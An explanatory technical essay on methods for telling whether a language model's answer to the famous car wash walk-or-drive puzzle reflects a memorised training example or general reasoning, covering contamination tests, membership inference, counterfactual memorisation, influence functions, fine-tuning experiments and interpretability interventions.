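A completion test works poorly on the car wash prompt because the prompt is so short. Given "I want to wash my car. The car wash is", a model might continue with "50 meters away" because it trained on the puzzle or because the phrase is a reasonable continuation. The tester could give the same opening to a model from before February 2026. If the older model hardly ever produces "50 meters" and the newer one nearly always does, the newer one has probably trained on the puzzle.

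### Guessing a missing answer option

Multiple-choice questions allow a different test. The tester hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is right, and asks it to write the hidden one. A model can often work out the right answer, but there are many ways to write a wrong one, so an exact match suggests that the model has trained on the question.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran this test on six models with 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of 57 subjects. In a second task, they hid the longest important word in the question and asked the model to fill it in. They flagged a question as memorised if the model's version of the option shared at least half its tokens with the original or the model got the hidden word exactly right.

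| Model | Hidden word right | Option exactly right | Option at least half right | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 15.0% | 37.6% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 19.9% | 43.5% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 13.1% | 37.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 21.4% | 42.7% | 73.7% |
| Average | 47.4% | 14.2% | 45.8% | 72.5% |

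Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the models have memorised the vast majority of these questions. But they compare the results with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, which would almost never produce the right word. A model that has learned English can do far better than that without having seen the question. If the other options are spring, summer and autumn, the missing one is easy to guess, and a model can often guess a hidden word from the rest of the sentence.

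The study needed a control group of new questions in the same style, because without one we don't know the test's false alarm rate. If models could fill in 40% of the hidden words in unpublished questions, a result of 47.4% on MMLU would mean little. The exact matches on wrong options are the most convincing evidence, but they average only 14.2%, and some of those will be easy guesses too.

DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a scoring problem than a kind of memory. It scored zero in 513 attempts to fill in a hidden word, while the other models got at least half right. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it stores the ideas in a question without the wording. But they also report that it scored only 29.2% on a separate set of MMLU questions, where guessing would be expected to score 25% and the other five models scored between 53% and 83%. A simpler explanation is that R1 wrote long replies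 and the scoring program couldn't find the answers in them.

The car wash prompt has no options to hide, but a tester could hide the number and ask the model to fill it in. The rest of the question gives little help in guessing that the distance is 50 metres. The tester would need to try the same thing with several new prompts, in case the model tends to answer "50" whenever a distance is missing.

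### Statistical tests of membership

If the provider reveals the model's probabilities, a tester can check whether the model predicts a text suspiciously well. Researchers call this membership inference. The simplest version measures the model's average loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. Other versions adjust for how predictable the text is in general, for example by comparing the loss with another model's.

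The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried six of these tests on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The AUCs were all between 0.487 and 0.513. With the threshold set so that 1% of unseen texts were wrongly flagged, the tests caught between 0.6% and 2.5% of the training texts.

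Earlier studies had reported better results partly because of how they chose the texts. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. Wikipedia's topics and style had changed between those dates, and the tests could detect that change. A program that only counted words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. *CheckMIABench* avoids this problem by taking a model partway through training and comparing texts it has already trained on with texts due later in the same shuffled order.

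A tester could easily make the same mistake with the car wash prompt by comparing it with puzzles from before the internet. Dates are useful for choosing a model that can't have seen a prompt, but they are a bad way to choose texts for this kind of test.

More elaborate tests do better. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) trained many extra models of up to a billion weights each for comparison, and still got AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) uses only the words the model found hardest to predict. On a set of clinical notes, this method had an AUC of 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and caught 12.4% of the training texts at a 1% false alarm rate.

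Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a text, and that this last test has the same error rates in this case. A positive result raises the chance to about 93%, but a negative one lowers it only to 47%, because the test misses most training texts. For the tests in *CheckMIABench*, a positive result would put the chance between about 38% and 71%, depending on the test and the model. The 71% comes from one test on the smallest model, and that test did worse on larger models.

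The number of exposures makes a big difference. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier study of fine-tuning, reported an AUC of 0.90 for 100-token passages that the model had seen ten times, but only 0.59 for those it had seen once. The car wash prompt is much shorter, so it would probably give a weaker signal after the same number of exposures.

### When the search finds the prompt

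Confirming that the training data contains a copy of the example doesn't show that the model needs that copy to answer correctly. A model that can already work out the answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 probably could, might later train on the prompt.

Training on a question can also teach a model to solve others like it. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half the problems in a test, then measured its accuracy on both halves. They did this with MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

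| Test | Before training | Half it trained on | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on problems it hadn't trained on, whereas on MBPP nearly all the improvement was on problems it had trained on. A search of the training data would have found exact copies in both cases, so it couldn't have revealed this difference. The improvement on MuSR may not generalise far, because the model did no better on a different set of detective stories. But its score on those was already close to chance, so they might have been too hard to show any benefit.

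A suspected leak also doesn't prove that a model has memorised the answers. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to problems from 19 collections of programming tasks and measured how sharply the performance of eight models fell. Researchers had long suspected that two of the collections, CVEFixes and Defects4J, had leaked into training data. Yet the models were less sensitive to changes in Defects4J than in other bug-repair collections, and hardly sensitive at all to changes in CVEFixes. This suggests that they weren't relying on stored answers, although a model that does badly on the original problem can't get much worse when the problem is changed.

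Once you find a copy in the training data, the best next step is to test the model on new problems. Rewarding wrong answers had raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH500, a test it had probably seen. On the newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only rewarding correct answers steadily improved its scores.

### The fine-tuning data

A developer who wanted to fix the car wash answer would most likely add the correct one to the fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely search. Djiré and colleagues point out that publications often leave out key information about the data used for training and fine-tuning. Even a complete search of the public web wouldn't find an example that the developer's staff wrote themselves.

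Fine-tuning data can be a tiny share of the training text and still contain much of a test. For OLMo 2 32B, it makes up about 0.03% of the tokens that OLMoTrace searches. In the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles the developer was using to evaluate the model. The developer had tried to filter out test questions and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could discover the copies only because the data was public.

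The tests described above are most needed when the training data is secret, but they may fail in that case. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried ten methods of detecting whether a model had trained on test questions. When researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on the questions together with written-out reasoning, its scores rose sharply, but almost all the methods did little better than guessing. One difficulty is that developers don't release the reasoning they train on, so a tester can check only the question and the final answer. In models that were just learning to reason, the methods did detect the fine-tuning at first, but further reinforcement learning on other problems made it hard to detect. A developer could therefore train a model on the car wash prompt with a full explanation, and a tester without access to the data would probably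 not detect it.

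## Train models with and without the example

Researchers can test directly whether a model needs the car wash prompt in its training data to answer "drive". They train two groups of models that are identical except that only one group's data includes the prompt, then compare their answers.

### Counterfactual memorisation as a number

Let *x* be the example, *S* a training set and *M* the performance on *x* of a model trained on *S*. Counterfactual memorisation is

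$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(S, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(S, x)]$$

where the first average covers models that trained on *x* and the second covers models that didn't. For the car wash prompt, *M* can be the share of runs in which the model says "drive".

If that share is 95% with the prompt and 20% without it, the score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and most of the models' success depends on training on the prompt. If the shares are 95% and 93%, the score is 0.02, and most of the models would have got the answer right anyway. Their success could come from a general ability or a default answer, so a tester would still need paired prompts to tell which.

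The formula uses averages because two models trained on identical data also differ, for example in their random starting weights. Suppose these differences alone give the success rate a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between one model trained with the prompt and one trained without it then has a standard error of 14 points. That is precise enough to detect a score of 0.75 but not to distinguish 0.02 from zero. Reducing the error to one point would take 200 models in each group.

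Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a practical way to measure this in image classifiers, using a definition from an earlier paper by Feldman. They trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 images. Every image was missing from about 30% of the models, so they could use the same models to score every image. Removing each image in turn and retraining often enough to average out the noise would have taken millions of runs.

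On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Deleting these lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for deleting the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test photographs that depended strongly on one memorised training photograph, usually a similar-looking one. A high score therefore doesn't rule out generalisation, because memorising an example can also help a model with new ones.

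Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For each of three collections of about two million documents, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and measured how often a model predicted the next token correctly. A news report in capital letters had a memorisation score of 0.65. A website's templated article about stock options scored only 0.04 because many other articles used the same template.

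Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). This would be a serious problem for a famous prompt. If ten other copies were spread independently over the collection, a random quarter of it would have only about a 6% chance of containing none of them. Nearly all the models trained on such a quarter "without" the prompt would therefore have been trained on a copy, and the score would be close to zero even if every model had memorised the answer. The tester has to add or remove all the copies together.

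The tester can also use the same models to measure how training on one text affects performance on another. The tester still compares models trained with and without *x*, but on a different prompt, such as the tyre shop question. Zhang and colleagues call the difference in performance counterfactual influence. They found the strongest influence between nearly identical documents, and weaker influence between reports of the same event. Their models had only about 112 million weights, though, and they suspect that more capable models would also show strong influence between texts with similar meanings but different words.

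### Insert the examples on purpose

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built matched models to study memorisation at a larger scale. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added. They chose at random how many times to add each item (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so the items they left out were a fair comparison. The models had one or eight billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

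In models trained on 100 billion tokens, including test questions just once in the training data raised accuracy on those questions for three tests, one of trivia and two of everyday reasoning. Accuracy mostly didn't improve on the tests' other questions, which were left out of the training data.

WinoGrande, another of the tests, resembles the gift card question. Each item is a sentence with a gap and two possible nouns to fill it, and most items have a twin in which a small change reverses the answer. Wei and colleagues added only one sentence from each pair to the training data. The models then did worse on the twins of those sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. Training on the right answer to one sentence had made them more likely to get its twin wrong, as would happen if they had memorised the answer.

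The effect of rewording depended on the material. A model trained on reworded exam questions failed to answer the originals, while one trained on reworded biographies could still supply personal details from them. When the researchers put WinoGrande questions into the training data in multiple-choice form but tested them as gaps to fill, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

Memorisation also depended on when items were inserted. Items inserted only in the first quarter of training were not memorised by the end, while items inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more than items spread throughout. Fine-tuning comes after this training, so a car wash example added then would have a good chance of staying memorised.

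Training one of the smaller models took 1,130 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), and training an eight-billion-weight model took 7,620, even with the shorter training text. Training 400 of the smaller models would take about 450,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what the whole project used. Wei and colleagues avoided this by averaging over thousands of inserted items instead of hundreds of retrained models, but a tester who cares about one prompt can't do that.

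### Vary the pressure to memorise

In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami kept the example in every model's training data and varied only α, the weight of an extra loss term that pushes the model to memorise:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}$$

The standard part is the ordinary training loss. The sharp part is the same loss computed after dividing the model's token scores by a temperature of 0.1, which greatly increases the penalty when a wrong token scores higher than the right one.

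They put some test questions into the training data with their answers and held the rest back. In the Turkish version of a test about causes and effects, these were the results:

| α | Questions in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 0.3 | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| 0.6 | 63.4% | 56.4% |

Turning the dial from 0 to 0.6 raised accuracy by 7.6 points on the questions included in training and by 0.8 points on the others. This is good evidence that a model can improve on questions it has seen without improving much on the rest of the test. The same pattern appeared in all 30 combinations of model and English test, and the effect was about twice as large in the largest model as in the smallest.

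The 7.6 points in the Turkish result may amount to only about four questions, if that experiment used 50 seen questions per test as the main ones did. The top row is also odd, because the model had trained on the seen questions several times but did no better on them than on the others. In *Hubble*, one copy was sometimes enough to make a difference. The held-back questions weren't variants of the seen ones, so the experiment can't show whether training on a question helps with close variants of it.

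### Compare saved versions of one model

Averages over many retrained models describe a training method. Someone who wants to know about one particular model can use the checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It works as follows:

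1. Measure how well the model predicts a batch of texts just before it trains on them.
2. Measure this again at a later checkpoint.
3. Measure the change between the same two checkpoints on texts that the model never trains on.
4. Subtract the second change from the first.

In symbols, for a batch *g* and a later checkpoint *c*,

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\text{unseen}) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\text{unseen})\right)$$

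where *Ȳ* is the average log-probability of the texts. If it rises by 8 for the batch and by 5 for unseen texts, the method attributes the remaining 3 to training on the batch.

This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without that training, and that the batch had no effect before the model reached it. The second assumption fails if earlier batches contained copies of the same texts.

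Lesci and colleagues tested the Pythia models on 14,300 training texts and 2,000 unseen ones. The models memorised every group of batches to some extent at first, but many of these effects were no longer detectable by the end of the first pass through the data. The last batches left the strongest traces. Memorisation was stronger when the learning rate was high and lasted longer in larger models.

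The method estimates an average for a group of texts, so it can't establish the effect of a single prompt. A developer could save checkpoints just before and after training on the batch that contains the car wash question, then compare any change in the answer "drive" with any change in the answers to some unpublished puzzles. But if the model got better at questions about errands for another reason between the two checkpoints, the estimated effect of the car wash question would include that improvement.

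### Estimate the effect of removing a document

Influence functions try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this formula:

$$I(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

If *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, *I* estimates how much *f* would rise if document *x* had more weight in training. The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on *x* moves the weights. *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how strongly the rest of the training data opposes a change to the weights in each direction. The first factor converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in *f*. Without *H*, this is the same kind of product that determines whether an update on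 one walk-or-drive prompt changes the answer to another.

Ruis and colleagues scored five million pretraining documents by their influence on two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. They used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model, then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
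|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The documents that mattered for reasoning often showed a method instead. For the larger model, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. This link was mostly absent between factual questions, and between questions that looked like the reasoning ones but needed no reasoning.

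Someone could look for the same difference in the car wash case. If the model has stored the answer, the most influential documents should be copies of the puzzle, and these should have little influence on its answer to the tyre shop question. If the model has a general ability, many of the same documents about errands should influence its answers to both questions.

The five million documents were a small sample of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps and these weren't influential. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, where a developer would probably add the car wash example.

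The method is a rough approximation. Lesci and colleagues list three conditions for it to be accurate, including that training has fully converged, and note that language models typically meet none of them. *H* is also far too large to calculate exactly for such models. In one test of the approximation, Ruis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random.

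*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked the scores by training 270 small models with different groups of data removed. It cautions that this check doesn't mean a score predicts the size of the effect, and that influence functions may miss redundancy, where removing one text has no effect but removing the whole group does. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the same concern. A hundred copies of the car wash puzzle could each get a tiny score even if together they determined the answer.

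### Ask whether the answer is likely anyway

The prior-aware measure from February 2026 needs no retraining. Tiwari and colleagues count a continuation *s* of an opening *p* as memorised if it passes two tests:

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

They estimated *P*(*s*) by averaging the probability of *s* over 5,000 random openings from the training data.

One study compared the ratio with counterfactual memorisation for 50 passages from Wikipedia, retraining a small model without each passage in turn. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratio accounts for about half of the variation in the memorisation scores. The ratio is useful for deciding which passages to examine first, but it is weak evidence of whether the model memorised any particular one.

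The threshold *n* is another weakness. Tiwari and colleagues set it by averaging the ratio over stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. They also haven't adapted the method to models trained with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which include every chat assistant.

For the car wash prompt, other walk-or-drive questions would be a better comparison than random openings. "Drive" might have a probability of 95% after the prompt and 0.01% after a random piece of web text, which gives a ratio of 9,500 however the model reached its answer. If "drive" averages 90% after other walk-or-drive questions, the ratio is 1.06, and the model probably has a default answer. If it averages 30%, the ratio is 3.2, and the answer depends on this prompt in particular. But a model that works out its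 answers would also give "drive" here and "walk" elsewhere, so the measure can detect a default but can't distinguish a stored answer from one the model has worked out.

### An affordable test for a famous prompt

Fine-tuning an open model on the example is much cheaper than pretraining one, and it still gives a real comparison between models with and without it. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the car wash prompt, but it could work like this:

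1. Choose an open model released before February 2026 that usually answers "walk".
2. Write about 30 unpublished variants that require the car and a twin for each one in which walking is right. Have a few people check them.
3. Prepare three fine-tuning sets that share the same ordinary questions and answers. Add the car wash prompt with "drive" to one set and an unrelated question to another. To the third, add a question about a trip of 20 kilometres, for which "drive" is the obvious answer.
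4. Train with 1, 4, 16 and 64 exposures to the added question, using five random seeds for each.
5. Measure the log-odds of "drive" and the written answers, with reasoning off and on if the model allows both.
6. Subtract the results for the set with the unrelated question from the results for the other two.

The set with the long trip shows how much of the change comes from rewarding the word "drive". If that set has the same effect as the one with the car wash prompt, the model hasn't learned anything specific to the puzzle.

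The whole plan needs 60 training runs. Zhang and Emami report that each run of a model with 1.1 billion weights took four to six hours on one GPU. At that rate, the plan would take 240 to 360 GPU-hours, compared with 1,130 for pretraining one of the smaller *Hubble* models.

The table shows how to read the change in the share of "drive" answers after training on the car wash prompt:

| Original prompt | Variants that need the car | Twins that don't | Likely meaning |
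|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | No change | The model stored the answer |
| Rises | Rises | No change | The example taught or brought out a more general skill |
| Rises | Rises | Rises equally | The model acquired "drive" as a default |
| Rises | No change, except at car washes | Rises only at car washes | The model tied "drive" to car washes |
| No change | No change | No change | The training was too weak, or the model already answered correctly |

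Real results will usually be mixed. Suppose "drive" becomes 80 points more common on the original, 30 points more common on the variants and 25 points more common on the twins. Selectivity has risen by only 30 − 25 = 5 points, so most of the apparent generalisation is the model answering "drive" more often in general.

### What the test can't settle

Results from a small model may not hold for a large one. In *Hubble*, the eight-billion-weight models memorised items after fewer copies than the one-billion-weight models did. The overall pattern of memorisation seems to carry over better than the amount, since Lesci and colleagues could use a model with 410 million weights to predict which stages of training left the strongest traces in one with 12 billion. A small model may also lack an ability that a single example would bring out in a larger one, so if the test finds only a stored answer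 in the small model, the larger one might still have learned something general from the same example.

Choosing a model from before February 2026 solves the problem of earlier copies only for that model. Anyone building a newer model without the prompt would also have to remove the near-duplicates.

The test also can't show what happened inside a commercial model. It can show that one example is enough to make some model consistently answer "drive", and whether that answer then extends to new errands. A commercial model may have started out different and been trained on different examples, and outsiders can't retrain it to check. Its developer could repeat just the fine-tuning without the car wash prompt and publish the comparison. That would reveal an answer learned during fine-tuning, but not one the model picked up from web pages in pretraining.

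## Examine the computation inside the model

Retraining can show whether a model needs a particular training example to give an answer, but not how the finished model produces that answer. Researchers who have the weights can study this directly by following the model's calculations, rather than tracing the answer back to training documents as influence functions do.

Two findings would point to a general ability. The first is that the model represents the step the problem requires, that the car has to be at the car wash, and its answer changes when someone alters that representation. The second is that the model still answers "drive" after someone disables the parts it uses to recite training text.

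A model's weights stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it processes a given prompt. In a causal intervention, researchers change some of the activations or weights and measure the effect on the answer.

Interventions matter because activations contain a lot of information that the model may not use. A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether, say, the car has to be present. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and that this field tends to produce false positives.

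A common intervention is patching, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes as replacing part of one run with the same part of a run on a different prompt. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, measure how much of the original answer survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{other}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{other}}}$$

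Here *z* is the model's score for the original answer. Suppose "drive" scores 6 on the car wash prompt and 2 on the gift card prompt. If copying one layer's activations from the gift card run into the car wash run lowers the score to 3, the result is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25. Replacing those activations removed three-quarters of the difference between the two prompts' scores.

### Does the answer pass through the right step?

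Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer by first working out that the state was Texas, or by having memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers found features for Texas, features being patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. When they replaced these with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the state as an intermediate step to reach the answer, but the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route.

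A similar test could work for the car wash. A researcher could measure how a model's activations differ between prompts about getting tyres fitted and prompts about paying a bill at the tyre shop, then add that difference while the model answers the gift card question. If the answer changes from "walk" to "drive", the model may be using the same representation for errands at both places.

The difference might only make the model more likely to recommend driving, though. To check, the researcher could add it while the model answers a question about whether someone buying a cable at a computer repair shop should bring their broken laptop. This should make the model more likely to say "bring it" if the difference represents that the thing being serviced has to be present, but not if it only favours driving.

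### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path produced a rough estimate, near 92. Another used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get the last digit, 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, but it used that table as part of a method that works on many sums. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

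This makes it hard to classify an answer by whether anything memorised went into it. A model that works out the car wash answer also has to use memorised facts about what happens at a car wash. The classification should depend on whether the memorised part is the whole answer or something the model can combine with other facts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a different method of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix. The two studies used different models and tools, so both descriptions could be right.

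### Memorised answers on top of correct reasoning

Du and colleagues separated memorisation from reasoning by training small models on some wrong answers. In one task, a model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples. In the main experiment, 5% of these had wrong totals, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. A wrong total differed from the right one in every position, so correct addition couldn't produce any of its digits.

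By the end of training, the model almost always gave the right totals for new sums and the wrong totals it had been trained on for mislabelled ones. It had learned to add first. After 4,000 updates, it gave the correct total for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those totals. It began to memorise the wrong totals only after about 5,000 updates.

Du and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of the finished model into the answer it would give if it stopped there, and looked at the first digit of the total. Just before the final layer, that digit was correct for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and matched the memorised digit for about 10%. At the final layer, it was correct for about 0% and matched the memorised digit for about 100%. The model was still doing much of the addition and then replacing the result.

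Correct reasoning inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the answer. The wrong labels revealed this because the two processes gave different results. For the car wash, a stored answer and a worked-out answer are both "drive", so the same readings couldn't show which process produced the model's answer. A researcher could instead fine-tune an open model to say "walk" for a few errands that need the car, then check whether the model still represents internally that the car is needed.

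The second task suggests that removing an intermediate result can disrupt memorised answers too, which makes the tests in this section harder to interpret. Its questions included "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work this out, the model has to identify the mentor, Drew, and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. It doesn't need Drew to give a memorised wrong answer. Yet removing the information about the mentor from the activations also made the memorised answers much less likely, though the effect on correct answers to new questions was larger.

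If removing the representation of "the car has to be there" stops a model from saying "drive", the model may still have a stored answer that relies on that representation. It would help to compare this prompt with new errands and to check whether changing the representation leads to the appropriate new answer, as it did with California.

The researchers also looked for the change that stored a wrong total. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums with totals between 7,000 and 9,000, such as 3536 + 4028 = 7564. After the model memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, the neuron's activation for that sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern of activation stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the neurons' activations from before memorisation, the model mostly stopped giving the wrong totals but could still add.

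These models had at most eight layers in the main experiments, and the addition model went through its training data about 600 times. Du and colleagues also trained a larger network from scratch, using the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and again saw the correct digit followed by the memorised one. None of the models wrote out any reasoning.

Huang and colleagues found a similar mixture in long memorised passages. They compared a model trained on the passages with one trained from the same checkpoint without them. The second model still correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the first had memorised. By copying activations from the first model into the second, they could make it produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. They concluded that models store a passage across many places and fill in part of it using their general knowledge of language.

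### Disable the weights used for recitation

If recitation used separate weights, a researcher could remove them and see which answers the model still gave. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came close to this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises as its weights shift in a particular direction.

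A shift that damages one memorised text may not affect most others. Averaged over many texts, the directions used for individual memories therefore look flat, while those that many texts share stay curved. The researchers removed the flatter directions from part of the network in three layers. This reduced the share of a set of memorised web passages that the model could complete exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which they hadn't used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

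They then measured how much of its original performance the model kept on other tasks:

| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

This is good evidence that models can do some kinds of reasoning without the weights they need for recitation. But the edit also made the correct next token in ordinary text about 17% less likely on average.

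A general skill can fail this test if it relies on weights that few other tasks use, and arithmetic may be an example. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorised such sums, or may need specialised weights for exact calculation.

The edit also reduced recall of rare facts. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. If the edit made a model say "walk" to the car wash question, it might have removed either a stored answer or some of the knowledge needed to work one out. The researcher would have to check that the model still knew what a car wash does and could still answer unpublished questions about errands.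 An answer that survived the edit would be easier to interpret, provided that the edit had removed other short answers known to be memorised. That would need checking, because Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on longer texts.

A memorised passage that seems to have been deleted may also still be in the model. Huang and colleagues tested older methods for removing memorised passages. After two of these methods, models could still recite 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56% when the researchers also tried shifted or reworded ones. When Merullo and colleagues tested their own edit with shifted prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. Anyone who disables a stored answer to the car wash prompt should therefore try several wordings before concluding that the answer is gone.

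### Why 9.11 seemed bigger than 9.8

Another famous prompt is the question of whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, or 9.8 in some versions. Many models used to answer that it was. Transluce, a research laboratory, examined this mistake in Llama 3.1 8B and found that disabling particular neurons changed the answer. Some of these neurons activated on Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8.

This suggests that the model could already compare decimals but that other associations interfered. A small change in how strongly each association affects the answer could therefore make the failure disappear in a new release.

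Disabling the neurons might also have just made the model more likely to answer "9.8", whatever the question. A paired test could ask which of two software versions is newer, 9.8 or 9.11, where the right answer is 9.11. If disabling the neurons makes the model choose 9.8 for software too, the intervention has only shifted it towards that answer.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) later studied the same mistake in the instruction-tuned version of that model. The model was wrong in every test when the question was in the standard chat format, and right every time with a plain "Q:" in front. The paper named features that might be involved, such as "length confusion" and "error blocker", but such names are hypotheses about what a feature does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers sometimes treat being able to read information from a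 model as proof that they can use it to control the model's behaviour.

### Is there a memorising mode?

Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposes that a model switches between a memorising mode and a generalising one, and that software can detect the first and steer the model towards the second. A probe reads the activations at one layer and gives a memorisation score *m* between 0 and 1. The software then changes the activations *a* to

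$$a' = a + \alpha\, m\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where *v* is the average activation in the generalising examples minus the average in the memorising ones, and α sets the maximum strength.

Llama 3 8B scored 62.1% on the school mathematics test GSM8K when it always chose the most likely token, and 68.3% with steering. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, steering raised its score from 55.4% to 61.8%. The 70B model also improved on both tests.

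The evidence for two modes is much weaker than these gains suggest. All the generalising examples came from GSM8K and all the memorising ones from TruthfulQA, so a probe could separate them perfectly by recognising mathematics, and *v* could point from trivia towards word problems. One sample reply from the steered model began with a statement that it would go step by step, so steering may have encouraged a more careful style of answering.

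The choice of examples creates another difficulty. Zhang kept mathematics problems only if the model's repeated answers varied a lot, and TruthfulQA questions only if the answers varied little. This excluded mathematics problems to which the model reliably gives much the same correct solution, which the probe needs to recognise if it is to be used on a famous prompt with a stable right answer.

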